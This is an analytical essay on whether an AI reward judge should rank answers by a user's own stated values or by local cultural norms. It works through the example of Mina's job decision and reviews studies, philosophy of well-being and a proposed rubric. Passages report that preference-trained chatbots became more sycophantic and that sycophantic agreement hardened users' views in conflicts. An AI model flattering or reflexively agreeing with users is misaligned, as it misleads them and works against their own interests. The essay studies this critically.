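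Sorting people into types by their values could reduce how much each user has to say. Sorensen and colleagues grouped people by which of a small set of profiles best explained their ratings. For toxicity and American political opinions, eight such groups predicted people's answers about as well as individual profiles did. The toxicity groups were spread almost evenly across demographic categories, so a user's background would have been a poor guide to their group. But for hate speech and moral judgments, the groups kept much less of the information in individual profiles, and a developer can't tell in advance how well groups would work for family decisions. A new user also has to rate something before the system can assign them to a group.

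Users may be willing to say what they value. Participants in *PRISM-X* gave an acceptability rating of 74 out of 100 to methods that rely on their explicit judgments, such as stating preferences or rating replies. They gave 53 to methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

### Predicting a choice and judging welfare

If a judge can't predict what Mina would say about her own values, there is little reason to trust it to rank answers by those values. Accuracy tests can therefore expose a bad personalizing judge. A high average score gives weaker assurance, because a judge could get the uncontroversial questions right and still misjudge the one value on which Mina's decision depends. In IndieValueCatalog, for example, models predicted statements about happiness and well-being more accurately than statements about economic values.

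Even a judge that knew exactly how much she values directing her own life could be wrong about how her parents would react to each answer. The tests above all compare a judge's predictions with what people said or chose, not with how things turned out for them, so they don't measure whether a judge can foresee such consequences.

People also choose answers that may not be good for them. In *PRISM-X*, the models trained on participants' preferences behaved more like a friend and were more sycophantic, meaning they flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Participants rated conversations with more of both traits higher, even after the researchers controlled for length. A judge that predicted these ratings perfectly would therefore reward flattery. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had already warned that preferences can conflict with self-interest, such as when people are short-sighted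 or lack information that the developer has.

A survey answer is also not a considered view of one's own good, since the respondent may have spent two seconds on it with no particular decision in mind. Value profiles might help because they let people revise what the system has inferred. Sorensen and colleagues compare this to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Reading "Loyal to family, but wants limits on what they can ask", Mina might realize that she has never set such a limit and wants to start, or she might decide that the sentence describes how she has behaved rather than how she wants to live. If she corrected the profile, it would summarize her past choices less accurately, so a test that scored it against those choices would count the correction as an error.

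## What if a person's stated values conflict with local norms?

Even if Mina tells the judge clearly what she wants, her wishes may conflict with what the people around her expect. Suppose one version of her wants to turn down the job and stay near her parents, although her friends in Toronto think a 27-year-old should put her career first. Another version wants the job, but her parents expect a daughter to stay close, and she dreads arguing with them. A judge that localizes by birthplace gives both women the same verdict.

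### How models choose between a norm and a preference

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces PACT, a test in which a model must either follow a cultural norm or allow a personal preference that conflicts with it. Each scenario has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country supplies the norm. In an Indian scenario, guests wait for the host before they eat, but the actor would rather start while the food is hot. The norms come from two existing collections, NormAd-ETI, which describes etiquette in 75 countries, and CultureAtlas, which draws on Wikipedia and covers 149. GPT-4o wrote a conflicting preference for each norm. Varying the ages, genders and countries of the two people produced 318,720 scenarios.

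The table shows how often each model allowed the preference.

| Model | NormAd-ETI | CultureAtlas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.8% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.1% | 23.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Llama and GPT most often let people depart from a norm, and Mistral almost never did. The middle of the ranking is less stable, because OLMo and DeepSeek change places depending on the collection. GPT's two figures match to the second decimal place, which may be a copying error, and in another of the paper's experiments, Llama allowed the preference 78% of the time. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the gap between Llama and Mistral is large enough to matter to a developer. Switching judge models could change whether the person's preference or the norm prevails, even with the same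 instructions.

Instruction tuning had no consistent effect either. It made Llama much more likely to allow preferences and Qwen slightly more so, but made Mistral and DeepSeek more likely to favor norms.

These averages combine three situations. In one, the actor wants to depart from the norm and the receiver wants it followed, as with the second Mina and her parents. In another, the actor favours the norm and the receiver doesn't, so "allowing the preference" means the actor gives way to the receiver. In the third, both would rather ignore the norm. Borah and colleagues tested larger versions of five of the models. Those versions allowed the preference in 26.2% of cases where both people held it, 8.7% where only the receiver did, and 1.9% where only the actor did.

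That doesn't prove that the models are too strict. Many scenarios take place in someone else's home, and a guest in Japan who would rather keep her shoes on has a good reason to take them off anyway. The model also had to decide what the actor should do, not what would be best for the actor, and good manners can require a small sacrifice. Mina is deciding where to live for years, so her own wishes should count for more.

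More worryingly, the importance of the preference made little difference. Models allowed 24.4% of low-stakes preferences, such as using whichever hand is free, and 23.5% of those involving health, diet, safety or privacy. The researchers sorted the preferences by keyword, and the more important ones may have conflicted with stricter norms. Still, a judge of welfare should distinguish between someone who declines a dish because it's inconvenient and someone who declines it because it will make her ill.

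### Why the country mattered more than age or gender

Borah and colleagues found that country had a larger effect on the models' choices (7.8 percentage points) than age (1 point) or gender (0.7 points). Models gave slightly more freedom to younger people and to women. They allowed preferences more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American countries than in most of Asia and the Middle East.

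The comparison is uneven, though, because changing the actor's age leaves the rest of the scenario the same, while changing the receiver's country usually changes the norm as well. If one country's scenarios are about religious ritual and another's are about tipping, models may have good reason to treat the countries differently. The researchers warn that the country figures partly reflect which kinds of norm the collections include.

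The models were also more lenient toward outsiders. They allowed the preference least often when the actor and receiver came from the same country, in about 12% of cases, compared with up to 17% when the actor came from elsewhere. Borah and colleagues suggest that the models' judgments reflect an assumption that locals should know the rules, while foreigners can be excused for breaking them.

This pattern may reflect a real difference in consequences, since people often forgive a visitor for a mistake they would resent in a neighbour, but it would be a poor guide to what Mina values. A judge that applied it might take her wish to leave less seriously than the same wish from a friend born in Canada, just because Mina and her parents come from the same country. Someone who grew up with a norm and still rejects it has probably thought about it more than a visitor has.

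### What people said about the same conflicts

Borah and colleagues also put 63 of the scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. Some scenarios were set in their own country, and others in a nearby or distant one. The researchers report 4,098 valid judgments, but 200 people answering two questions about seven scenarios each would give 2,800, and they don't explain the difference.

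| Setting of the scenario | Would follow the norm themselves | Say most people would consider the norm appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| Nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| Distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

Agreement, the share of a group that chose the more popular option, was lowest when people judged their own country. This may be because locals know the exceptions to a rule, while outsiders apply it as stated. The instructions also told participants which option followed the local expectation, so someone who knew nothing about Nepal could accept that description, while a Nepali could disagree with it.

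The paper's agreement figures show less consensus than they appear to. Percentages such as 20% and 83.3% in its examples suggest groups of five or six people. If five people answered by tossing coins, the larger side would still average about 69%, so 80% agreement leaves considerable room for dispute.

The participants were most willing to break a norm at home and least willing far away, whereas the models were strictest with locals. However, one test asked people what they would do, and the other asked models what somebody should do. Even so, a judge that treats belonging to a culture as a reason to enforce its norms may be strictest with the people who feel most free to ignore them.

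A norm can differ from what people value. In a Brazilian example, it is late and a host offers coffee to a guest who would rather avoid the caffeine. Of the Brazilians who answered, 80% thought most people would consider it appropriate to accept, but only 20% would accept themselves. A judge that inferred their values from the norm would be wrong about most of them, even though it had described the norm correctly.

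A country's level of individualism didn't predict whether its people would depart from norms in this way. Brazilians chose the personal preference for themselves 42% of the time, but thought others would approve of it only 30% of the time. The United States scores far higher on individualism, yet Americans chose it for themselves 23% of the time and thought others would approve of it 27% of the time. Some Americans may have wanted to be more polite than they thought the situation required.

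Finally, Borah and colleagues tested whether the models could identify which scenarios divide people. They had each model answer in the role of people from different countries and groups, then checked whether its answers varied most on the scenarios where human answers did. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. The human groups were small, which makes the measure of their disagreement noisy, so even a perfect model would score well below 1. But a judge that can't recognize a contested norm is likely to present one side of a local disagreement as the local view.

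The test has two other limits that matter for Mina. First, a model wrote the preferences. Human reviewers found 96% of a sample plausible, but nobody in those situations had expressed them. Second, the test offered only two answers, whereas a real guest can explain why she is declining coffee and ask for water, and Mina can look for an arrangement that neither answer mentions.

### Is it good for people to get what they want?

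Borah and colleagues treat neither option as correct. To say which serves the user, a judge needs some view of well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective list theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. They would therefore treat Mina's values and her culture only as evidence about which choice she would enjoy more, and either could be misleading.

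Desire theories support personalization most strongly, because they hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. But some versions give priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, so a judge can't just count the desires Mina mentions. Under these versions, the second Mina's wish for a career could outweigh her wish to avoid an awful phone call on Sunday, even if she writes only about the call.

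Desires can also rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, but he chooses to remain a monk because he doesn't know what those other lives would be like. Some philosophers therefore look to what people would want if they were fully informed. If the first Mina has never lived away from her parents, she might feel differently after a year in another city.

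But a judge can't replace Mina's desires with the ones she would have if she were better informed. On a desire theory, she benefits only from getting something she actually wants. If information would change her mind, the judge should favour an answer that provides it, such as a suggestion to spend a week in the other city before deciding.

Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. This limits how far a judge should adapt to either a person's stated values or local norms. If close relationships are on the list, they are good for Mina even if she says she doesn't care about them. If living by one's own informed choices is also on the list, it is good for her even if her culture doesn't value it for daughters. Her circumstances and culture still determine how she can obtain these goods. For example,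 she might keep a close relationship with her parents through weekly dinners or through long visits twice a year.

A list alone doesn't rank A and B, because each answer protects something on it. The encyclopedia gives a similar example of people weighing one part of their well-being against another: a well-paid job many miles from friends and family. Whoever wrote the list would still have to decide how much each item counts, and Mina's own values are an obvious source for those weights.

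Critics call such theories elitist because they imply that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. A hybrid theory avoids this objection by counting an item only if the person also wants or enjoys it. Under that theory, closeness to her parents would do the second Mina little good if she stayed and resented every dinner. Even someone who rejects the hybrid theory need not support pressuring her, because a theory of what is good for people doesn't determine when others may interfere.

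None of these theories uses local norms as the standard for a good life. Most philosophers also think that one account of well-being applies to everyone, though different lives can be good for different people under the same account. Korean norms can help predict what Mina values or what will happen to her, but a defender of localization who wants them to set the standard for what is good for her needs a further argument.

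### Treating Mina as an individual

Even if group averages improve a judge's guesses, people often object to using them because everyone deserves to be treated as an individual. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson argues that people are individuals in the morally important sense because they can reflect on their desires and partly make their own lives. He says that respecting them as individuals means giving reasonable weight to the choices through which they have done so, at least when evidence of those choices is relevant and available.

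Eidelson's account allows the use of statistics. He gives the example of a job applicant rejected for a criminal record despite obvious evidence that the applicant has changed. The record may be relevant, but the employer wrongs the applicant by ignoring what he has since made of himself. Eidelson thinks race, too, may sometimes be needed to interpret other evidence correctly, but an inference from race fails to respect a person's individuality when it leads others to disregard what that person's own choices reveal.

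On this account, a judge that knows only Mina's birthplace could therefore use it without disrespecting her individuality. Once she has written that she wants the job, or that she has chosen to stay, the judge wrongs her if it keeps ranking answers by the Korean average. Her statement doesn't have to decide the verdict, because Eidelson asks that it be given reasonable weight, and a remark made in anger may deserve less weight than ten years of choices.

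Eidelson also distinguishes acts that are disrespectful in themselves from acts that are disrespectful by convention, such as a rude gesture. Many users would feel insulted to learn that a system had guessed their values from their ethnicity, even if the guess was careful. A developer has a reason to avoid that insult even if Eidelson is right that the inference isn't disrespectful in itself.

### Who speaks for a culture?

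Any judge that adapts to local culture also has to rely on someone's account of that culture. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political theorist Susan Moller Okin (1997) argued that efforts to protect minority cultures can harm women within them. In one of her examples, France quietly allowed immigrant men to bring several wives into the country during the 1980s. The wives later told reporters that polygamy was barely tolerable in the countries they had left and unbearable in France. Anyone who had treated polygamy as these families' shared custom would have overlooked the views of at least half the people in each marriage.

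In a reply to Okin, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh summarizes her view that a minority's self-appointed leaders, almost always men, should not be its only spokesmen. A judge has a similar problem if it learned about Korean families from etiquette guides, encyclopedia articles and old novels. Those sources may record what parents expect of daughters more fully than what daughters think of those expectations. A representative survey does better because it includes daughters, but its average combines the answers of people who benefit from a norm with those of people it burdens.

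The literary theorist Homi Bhabha objected that Okin herself portrayed minority cultures as "monolithic" by relying on criminal cases in which immigrant men cited their culture as a defence. Someone judging what serves a user could make the same mistake while trying to protect women, by assuming that any Korean daughter who wants to stay near her parents must be controlled by them. Listening to Mina avoids both this mistake and the one Okin warned about, provided that what she says is a good guide to her interests.

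### Preferences shaped by a lack of options

Some philosophers doubt that a person's stated values are always a reliable guide to what serves them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster analysed adaptive preferences, which people form by lowering their desires to match what they can get. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox said he disliked grapes, a judge who relied on stated values would conclude that he had lost nothing.

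Martha Nussbaum discusses more serious cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Vasanti, a woman in Ahmedabad, India, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the violence was bad but saw it as part of a woman's lot. A judge that deferred to this view might have favoured advice on keeping the peace at home over information about how to leave. Nussbaum's remedy is a list of central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, such as living free from violence. People may decline to use most of these capabilities if they have a real choice.

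Outsiders may dismiss any preference they find strange. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), Uma Narayan describes women in a Sufi community in Delhi who veil and live in seclusion. They dislike some of the restrictions, but they value their standing in the community and know what they would lose by defying it. Narayan sees them as bargaining under pressure, not as prisoners or dupes. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman similarly holds that a woman can be autonomous if she has reflected on a life of serving her husband and endorses it, and that denying this shows her too little respect.

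Serene Khader takes a middle position in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that arose under bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up under better ones. Having such a preference doesn't make someone incapable of running her own life. She may have made the best trade-off available, in which case taking away what she chose leaves her worse off. Khader wants outsiders to talk with people about their preferences and improve their options rather than decide for them.

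The first Mina doesn't come close to meeting Khader's conditions. Living near one's parents is compatible with a flourishing life, and she has a real job offer to turn down. But if her parents held her passport or had told her all her life that women fail at careers, a judge would have reason to favour an answer that told her about her options and left the choice to her.

A judge should also consider social pressure when a preference matches the majority's norms. The second Mina may want the job partly because everyone she knows in Toronto measures success by promotions. A judge who looks for such pressure only when a preference matches a minority's norms treats the majority's norms as culturally neutral.

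### Agreement that only pleases the user

Adapting to Mina's values is different from telling her she is right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

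Suppose that after an argument, the second Mina writes that her parents are selfish and asks the chatbot to agree. Agreeing would match her mood, but if she has also said that she wants to keep them in her life, it would work against one of her own values. A judge that personalizes well would mark the answer down for that reason, without appealing to Korean norms about respect for parents.

### The cost of breaking a norm

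On every theory above, Mina's welfare also depends on what she would lose by defying her parents, which could include other relatives' support and money she was counting on for the move.

The penalties vary from place to place. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand et al., 2011) compared the strength of norms and tolerance of deviance in 33 nations. South Korea was among the five tightest, with strong norms and little tolerance of deviance. But participants answered questions about society in general and about behaviour in places such as banks, libraries and parks, so the study can't show how one couple in their fifties or sixties will react to their daughter's move.

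People can also overestimate the penalty for breaking a norm because they assume that others who obey it support it. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. After the researchers corrected this belief in one group, 32% of that group signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the other men. Mina may be making a similar mistake if she has never asked her parents how they would feel. An answer that encouraged her to find out could serve her better than one based on the assumption that they would disapprove.

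A judge also needs to know whether a norm is only an obstacle for Mina or partly one of her values. One way to find out is to ask her whether she would go if her parents were happy to see her leave. If she says yes at once, the norm matters to her only because of their reaction. If she would still feel that a daughter ought to stay, the norm is also one of her own values, even though it conflicts with her ambition.

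The toy calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose the second Mina puts a weight of 0.8 on directing her own life. With the original ratings, A beats B by 7.0 to 5.4. If her parents would cut off contact, A's rating for protecting the family bond falls from 3 to 1, but A still wins by 6.6 to 5.4. If they would also withdraw money she needs for the move, she might have to give up the job within months. If that risk lowers A's rating for directing her own life from 8 to 6, A's total drops to 5.0 and B wins.

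A judge that replaced Mina's weight with the invented Korean average of 0.4 would also have picked B, by 6.2 to 5.0, but without considering the money or her parents' reaction, so the two judges agree only by coincidence. If Mina adds that she has savings and that her parents always accept her choices eventually, the judge that uses her own weight goes back to A, while the one that uses the average still picks B. A judge that used the average and also lowered A's ratings would count the same norm twice, first by wrongly assuming Mina shares it and again by counting its consequences for her.

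Neither answer suits the second Mina very well. A's advice to set boundaries may start the quarrel she fears, and B's advice would limit a move she wants to make. A better reply would help her accept the job and plan how to tell her parents, perhaps in person and with dates for her first visits home already set.

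## How can a judge use both kinds of information?

The judge that used the Korean average for the second Mina was wrong to keep using it after she had said what she wanted. An average does less harm as a starting point that the judge adjusts towards Mina's own statements as she makes more of them. Statisticians call this hierarchical estimation because the calculation has one level for groups and another for the people in them.

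### Moving from the group to the person

Each thing Mina says about a value is an imperfect measurement of it, since she may exaggerate, or be thinking of a different situation. The judge combines her statements with the group average like this:

estimate = *k* × (average of her statements) + (1 − *k*) × (group average)

*k* = *W* / (*W* + *E*/*n*)

*W* is the variance, or squared standard deviation, among members of the group. *E* is the variance of the error in a single statement, and *n* is the number of statements. Before Mina says anything, *k* is 0 and the estimate is the group average. As *n* grows, *k* approaches 1 and the group average counts for less. A large *W* also raises *k*, because the average predicts individuals poorly when they differ widely.

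Suppose the overall variance is 1 and the between-group share is 16.6%, the figure for individualism, so *W* is 0.834. Suppose also that *E* is 0.5 and that the errors in different statements are independent. The expected squared error is then 1/(1/*W* + *n*/*E*). If the user's country is unknown, a judge can use the same formulas with the world average and a *W* of 1.

| Statements | *k* with the country | Squared error without the country | Squared error with the country | Reduction |
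|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.834 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.143 | 0.139 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 1% |

One relevant statement from the user alone cuts the squared error by two-thirds. Knowing only the user's country cuts it by a sixth, and most of that benefit disappears once the user has made one relevant statement.

The error variance of 0.5 is an assumption, and real statements may be much noisier. If *E* were 2, knowing the country would still reduce the error by 12% after one statement and 7% after three. The gain is also larger on subjects where countries differ more. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* lists religion, sexuality, trust and other social ties, and beliefs about outsiders among these subjects. For views on sexuality, where the share is 31%, the reductions with *E* at 0.5 are 13% after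 one statement and 6% after three.

The country's contribution also depends on whether the errors in Mina's statements are independent. If half of the error variance is shared across everything she says, that contribution never falls below about 4%, however long she talks.

All these figures assume that the judge has the right average. If its estimate of the Korean average is off by more than about 0.4 standard deviations, it would do better to ignore the country of a Korean user who has said nothing. A judge that put every country on the correct side of the world average, but at twice its true distance, would lose the whole 17%. The experiments with labels showed that some models do exaggerate differences between groups.

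A small average gain can still change the judge's choice in a close case. Suppose the same proportions apply to the weight Mina puts on directing her own life, and her first statement points to 0.65. Starting from the invented Korean average of 0.40, the judge estimates 0.56, just below the threshold of 0.57, and picks answer B. If her second statement also points to 0.65, the estimate rises to 0.59 and the judge picks A.

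In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) applied this kind of formula to the ratings people gave chatbots in PRISM. Some participants gave high marks to nearly everything, and some used only part of the 100-point scale. For each of 1,394 participants, Raj fitted a line that converted a reward model's score into that person's rating, then pulled the line towards the average for all participants, more strongly when the person's ratings were few or erratic.

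With one line for everyone, the typical error in predicting a new rating was 25.5 points. Fitting each person separately reduced it to 23.7, and adding the pull towards the average reduced it to 23.3. Starting from a group helped, but most of the gain came from the person's own ratings. Raj also checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English could replace the individual fit. Only gender had a significant effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in how generously people rated.

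The study supports the method more than it supports any use of culture. Raj started from the average of all participants rather than of each country, and corrected for how people use a scale rather than for what they value. The correction hardly ever changes which of two answers scores higher for a person, because it stretches and shifts both scores in the same way. In the test, the share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%. The correction does change the size of the gap between the two scores, which affects how strongly training pushes a chatbot towards the higher-scoring answer. In a test on another dataset, the method made predictions worse for two of three Llama models.

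### Is an accurate guess fair?

Suppose a friend of Mina's, born in Toronto, sends the same message and makes the same first statement. Starting from the invented Canadian average of 0.70, the judge estimates the friend's weight at 0.67 and picks A for her, although it picks B for Mina. Mina has to say more than her friend before the judge treats her ambition as real. Both estimates may be the best available on average, but that doesn't give Mina a reason to accept the difference.

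Pulling estimates towards the group average also makes them more accurate for typical members and less accurate for the people who differ most from their group. With the numbers in the table, if a user's value is two standard deviations from her group's average, the judge's expected squared error after one statement is 0.66. It would be 0.50 if the judge took her statement at face value. For someone exactly at the average, the pull lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.20. The extra error for the unusual user shrinks as she says more. After three statements, her error is 0.21 with the pull and 0.17 without it.

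Medicine has the same problem. *Racial Categories in Medical Practice* warns that clinicians may pay more attention to what they think they know about a "type" of patient than to the patient in front of them.

Defenders of group averages reply that a judge needs some starting assumption about a user, and that a judge that leaves out the country still pulls her towards an average, that of everyone whose choices trained it. If eight of every ten of those people resemble the invented Canadians and two resemble the invented Koreans, the pooled average is 0.64, and a user who has said nothing about her values gets A. This disadvantages users whose countries are far from the pooled average.

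There is some evidence, including the individualist lean in Jeripity Venkata's audit, that language models' defaults favour one part of the world. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models' answers to survey questions remain biased towards Western-oriented views even when the prompt names another country. This supports the claim that ignoring culture isn't neutral, but weakens the case for adding a country label, since the label didn't remove the bias. In that study, describing people by their values improved predictions, most of all for countries that the models represented poorly.

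The reply is right that every judge has a starting point, but that doesn't show that the starting point should be the user's country, or justify turning a weak guess into a firm verdict. If individuals within each country vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, Mina's estimate of 0.56 has a typical error of 0.18. The chance that A suits her better is then about 47%, and for her friend it is about 70%. A judge that reported those probabilities would still treat the two women differently, but it would be clear that the judge doesn't know whether Mina should stay near her parents. A developer could decide that neither figure is high enough for a verdict, in which case both women would get a question instead.

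### How doctors ask about culture

Doctors who treat patients from many backgrounds have tried to use culture without reducing people to it. Medical schools in the United States teach "cultural competency". In *Anthropology in the Clinic*, Kleinman and Benson (2006) criticize this teaching for often becoming a list of traits, such as what Mexican patients believe about illness or how to behave with Chinese patients. As counterexamples, they point out that millions of Chinese people don't eat pork and that Kleinman, who is Jewish, loves it.

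One of their cases shows how a list of traits can hide a person's circumstances. A Mexican man in California, whose wife had died of AIDS, wasn't bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly. The staff assumed that he had a radically different cultural understanding of the disease. An anthropologist who talked to him found that he understood HIV and its treatment very well. He didn't have time for all the appointments because he was a badly paid bus driver who often worked late shifts. A judge that started from "Mexican beliefs about illness" would have rewarded a response that patiently explained the virus, but he needed an appointment that fitted his shifts.

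Background did matter in another case. A Chinese student in the United States was getting better on treatment for depression and anxiety, then dropped out and refused further contact. Her cousin was in hospital in Beijing with chronic mental illness, and her family felt such strong stigma about it that she couldn't accept a diagnosis with "disorder" in its name. She explained that doctors in China would call her condition neurasthenia or stress-related, and the clinic reconnected with her by using that label. Kleinman and Benson add that many Chinese people now accept a diagnosis of depression, so the same change of wording could be wrong for another Chinese patient.

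Kleinman and Benson propose six steps for an interview. The first is to ask about the patient's ethnic identity and whether it matters to them. Later steps cover what is at stake for the patient, how they explain the illness, and the practical stresses in their life. Asking about those stresses would have uncovered the bus driver's shifts. In another step, clinicians examine the assumptions they bring from medicine's own culture, which are similar to a judge's defaults. If a busy doctor has time for only one thing, Kleinman and Benson recommend asking patients what matters most to them. They also warn that some patients find attention to their culture intrusive or stigmatizing.

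Two cases can't establish that such interviews improve care, and Kleinman and Benson complain that research on cultural competency lacks good evidence of benefit. Psychiatrists have since studied a standard interview of this kind, the Cultural Formulation Interview, which the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013 in DSM-5, its manual of mental disorders. The European Psychiatric Association's *EPA guidance on cultural competence training* describes 16 questions that take about 20 minutes. They cover how patients understand their problem, what they think caused it, how they have coped, and what help they want. The interviewer also asks which parts of their background or identity matter most to them and whether any of these affect the problem, so patients interpret their own background and the interviewer doesn't need a list of cultural traits.

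*Feasibility, acceptability and clinical utility of the Cultural Formulation Interview* (Lewis-Fernández, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2017) reports the field trial of a 14-question version, with 318 patients and 75 clinicians in six countries. On a scale from −2 to +2, patients gave it average ratings of 1.26 to 1.33 for being practical, acceptable and useful. Clinicians rated it lower, at 0.93 to 0.98 for acceptability and usefulness and 0.75 for practicality. The interview took 23 minutes on average, out of a first appointment of 54 minutes, though clinicians got faster after their first attempt.

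These ratings measure whether people liked the interview, not whether it helped. The trial had no comparison group, and some of its researchers had helped develop the interview. The patients' scores also leave out two questions, which asked whether the interview was too personal and whether it took longer than they wanted. The researchers dropped these questions because the answers didn't fit with the others, possibly because the wording was negative. That was a reasonable statistical decision, but it removed the question closest to Kleinman and Benson's worry about intrusion.

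A randomized trial in Stockholm gives better evidence of what the interview changes. *Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice* (Wallin, Galanti and colleagues, 2022) compared 134 new patients who had the interview with 122 who had only the usual assessment. Clinicians diagnosed depression in 33.6% of the first group and 27.9% of the second, a difference that chance could explain. The gap was wider among patients whose first language wasn't Swedish (42% against 26%), but there were only 103 of them, and this difference wasn't statistically significant either. The interview didn't reduce the number of patients who still had no definite diagnosis, and even a clear rise in diagnoses wouldn't have shown that patients got better.

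There is still little evidence about outcomes. *Integrating the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview in the child mental health assessment* (Viksten Assel, Åhlén and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial meant to measure children's symptoms and quality of life, which ended early after recruiting 57 of the 248 participants it needed. Clinicians may not use the interview even when they have it. *Symptom vs context* (Silvius, Antezana and Ghane, 2024) reports that staff at a large Dutch mental health organization used it in 13.2% of first appointments, although the organization provided a course, coaches and a form with the questions built in.

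Lack of time is one explanation, but *Culture hidden in plain sight* (Deshmukh, Lakhani and Paralikar, 2026) suggests another that matters more for a judge. It reviews ten papers on the experiences of 128 clinicians in nine countries. Patients talked about family obligations and money troubles, and many clinicians didn't see what this had to do with culture. Those who did were often unsure how it should affect treatment. Clinicians also felt awkward asking about identity. An AI system can ask 16 questions without feeling awkward, but a judge could easily repeat the other failure if its prompt includes all the relevant facts but no instruction on what to do with each of them.

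### A sample rubric

The rubric proposed below uses each kind of information for a separate purpose. It draws on the arguments above, and no study has tested it.

1. Start with what the user has said about what matters to them. Give most weight to statements about the decision at hand, and less to old or general remarks.
2. Treat local laws, customs and other people's likely reactions as circumstances. Use them to work out what would happen if the user followed each answer, not to decide what the user values. If the user describes their own situation, prefer that description to general knowledge about the place.
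3. Use a group average only if the user agreed to this use of their background, and only on points where they have said little. Express it as a range or a probability, and never describe it as the user's own view.
4. Work out whether the verdict would change within the plausible range of anything still unknown. If it would, prefer an answer that asks about it, or one that explains how the choice depends on it. If neither answer does so, return "undecided".
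5. Name the statement, circumstance or average that decided the verdict.

The fourth rule needs a limit, or training will produce a chatbot that answers every question with another question. A question is worth asking if the reply could change the advice and the stakes justify the delay. In the toy calculation, A's lead over B is 7*w* − 4 points. If *w* is estimated at 0.56 with a typical error of 0.18, learning Mina's exact weight would improve the chosen answer by about 0.46 points on average on the ten-point scale. If the estimate were 0.85 with the same error, the improvement would be about 0.04 points, because A would almost certainly win anyway. A judge that ranks answers in words can't calculate this precisely, but it can check whether a plausible reply would change which answer it prefers.

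Mina's first message suggests that both the job and her parents matter to her, but not which matters more. Her parents' wish counts as a circumstance under the second rule. If she has agreed to let the judge use her background, the Korean average makes it somewhat more likely that she gives her own plans a low weight, but plausible weights still fall on both sides of 0.57. The judge therefore returns "undecided" for A and B. It would rank both below a reply that gave her useful facts about delaying a start date and asked what she would find hardest to give up.

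Suppose Mina answers that she would regret losing the job more than a quarrel, as long as she can get home quickly if her father falls ill. The first rule now settles most of the case. Her statement is about this decision, so the judge no longer needs the Korean average. The judge still needs to know how far away the other city is and whether a new employee there can take leave at short notice. If she could be home in three hours and the employer allows emergency leave, the judge should prefer A, but mark it down for telling her to set boundaries when she hadn't asked for that advice. If she couldn't take leave for the first six months, B's suggestion of a later start date might be more useful. In both cases, the fifth rule requires the judge to name the travel time or the leave policy as the reason, so that Mina or a developer can check it.

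### Testing the judge

A judge can repeat these rules and still rank answers by stereotype, so the developer has to test its rankings. The tests below are also proposals, although researchers have tried parts of them in earlier studies.

A developer can test the judge by changing only the country label. In a conversation where Mina has said that the job comes first, the developer replaces "I grew up in Seoul" with "I grew up in Toronto". The verdict should stay the same. The test also needs cases where the verdict should change, such as a question about what to bring to a funeral in the user's own country. Otherwise, a judge that ignored every label would get a perfect score. A reviewer who knows both places should decide beforehand which verdicts should change.

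A judge's verdict can change even when nothing in the case has changed. Wightman and colleagues asked each model each survey question 20 times, and a judge needs similar repetition, with the order of the answers swapped. If the verdict flips in 12% of cases after a change of label and in 5% when nothing changes, the label accounts for about seven percentage points. The effect of language needs to be tested separately from that of the label. Jeripity Venkata varied the two independently, but couldn't do so for Nigeria, where English was both the local language and the language of the standard prompts.

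Hierarchical estimation fails a strict version of this test because, by design, its estimate for a user who has said little depends on her country. The developer has to decide how much of this dependence is acceptable. A defensible standard would let her country change the judge's stated probability until she has spoken about the value in question. After that, the standard would count any reversal of the verdict due to her country as a fault.

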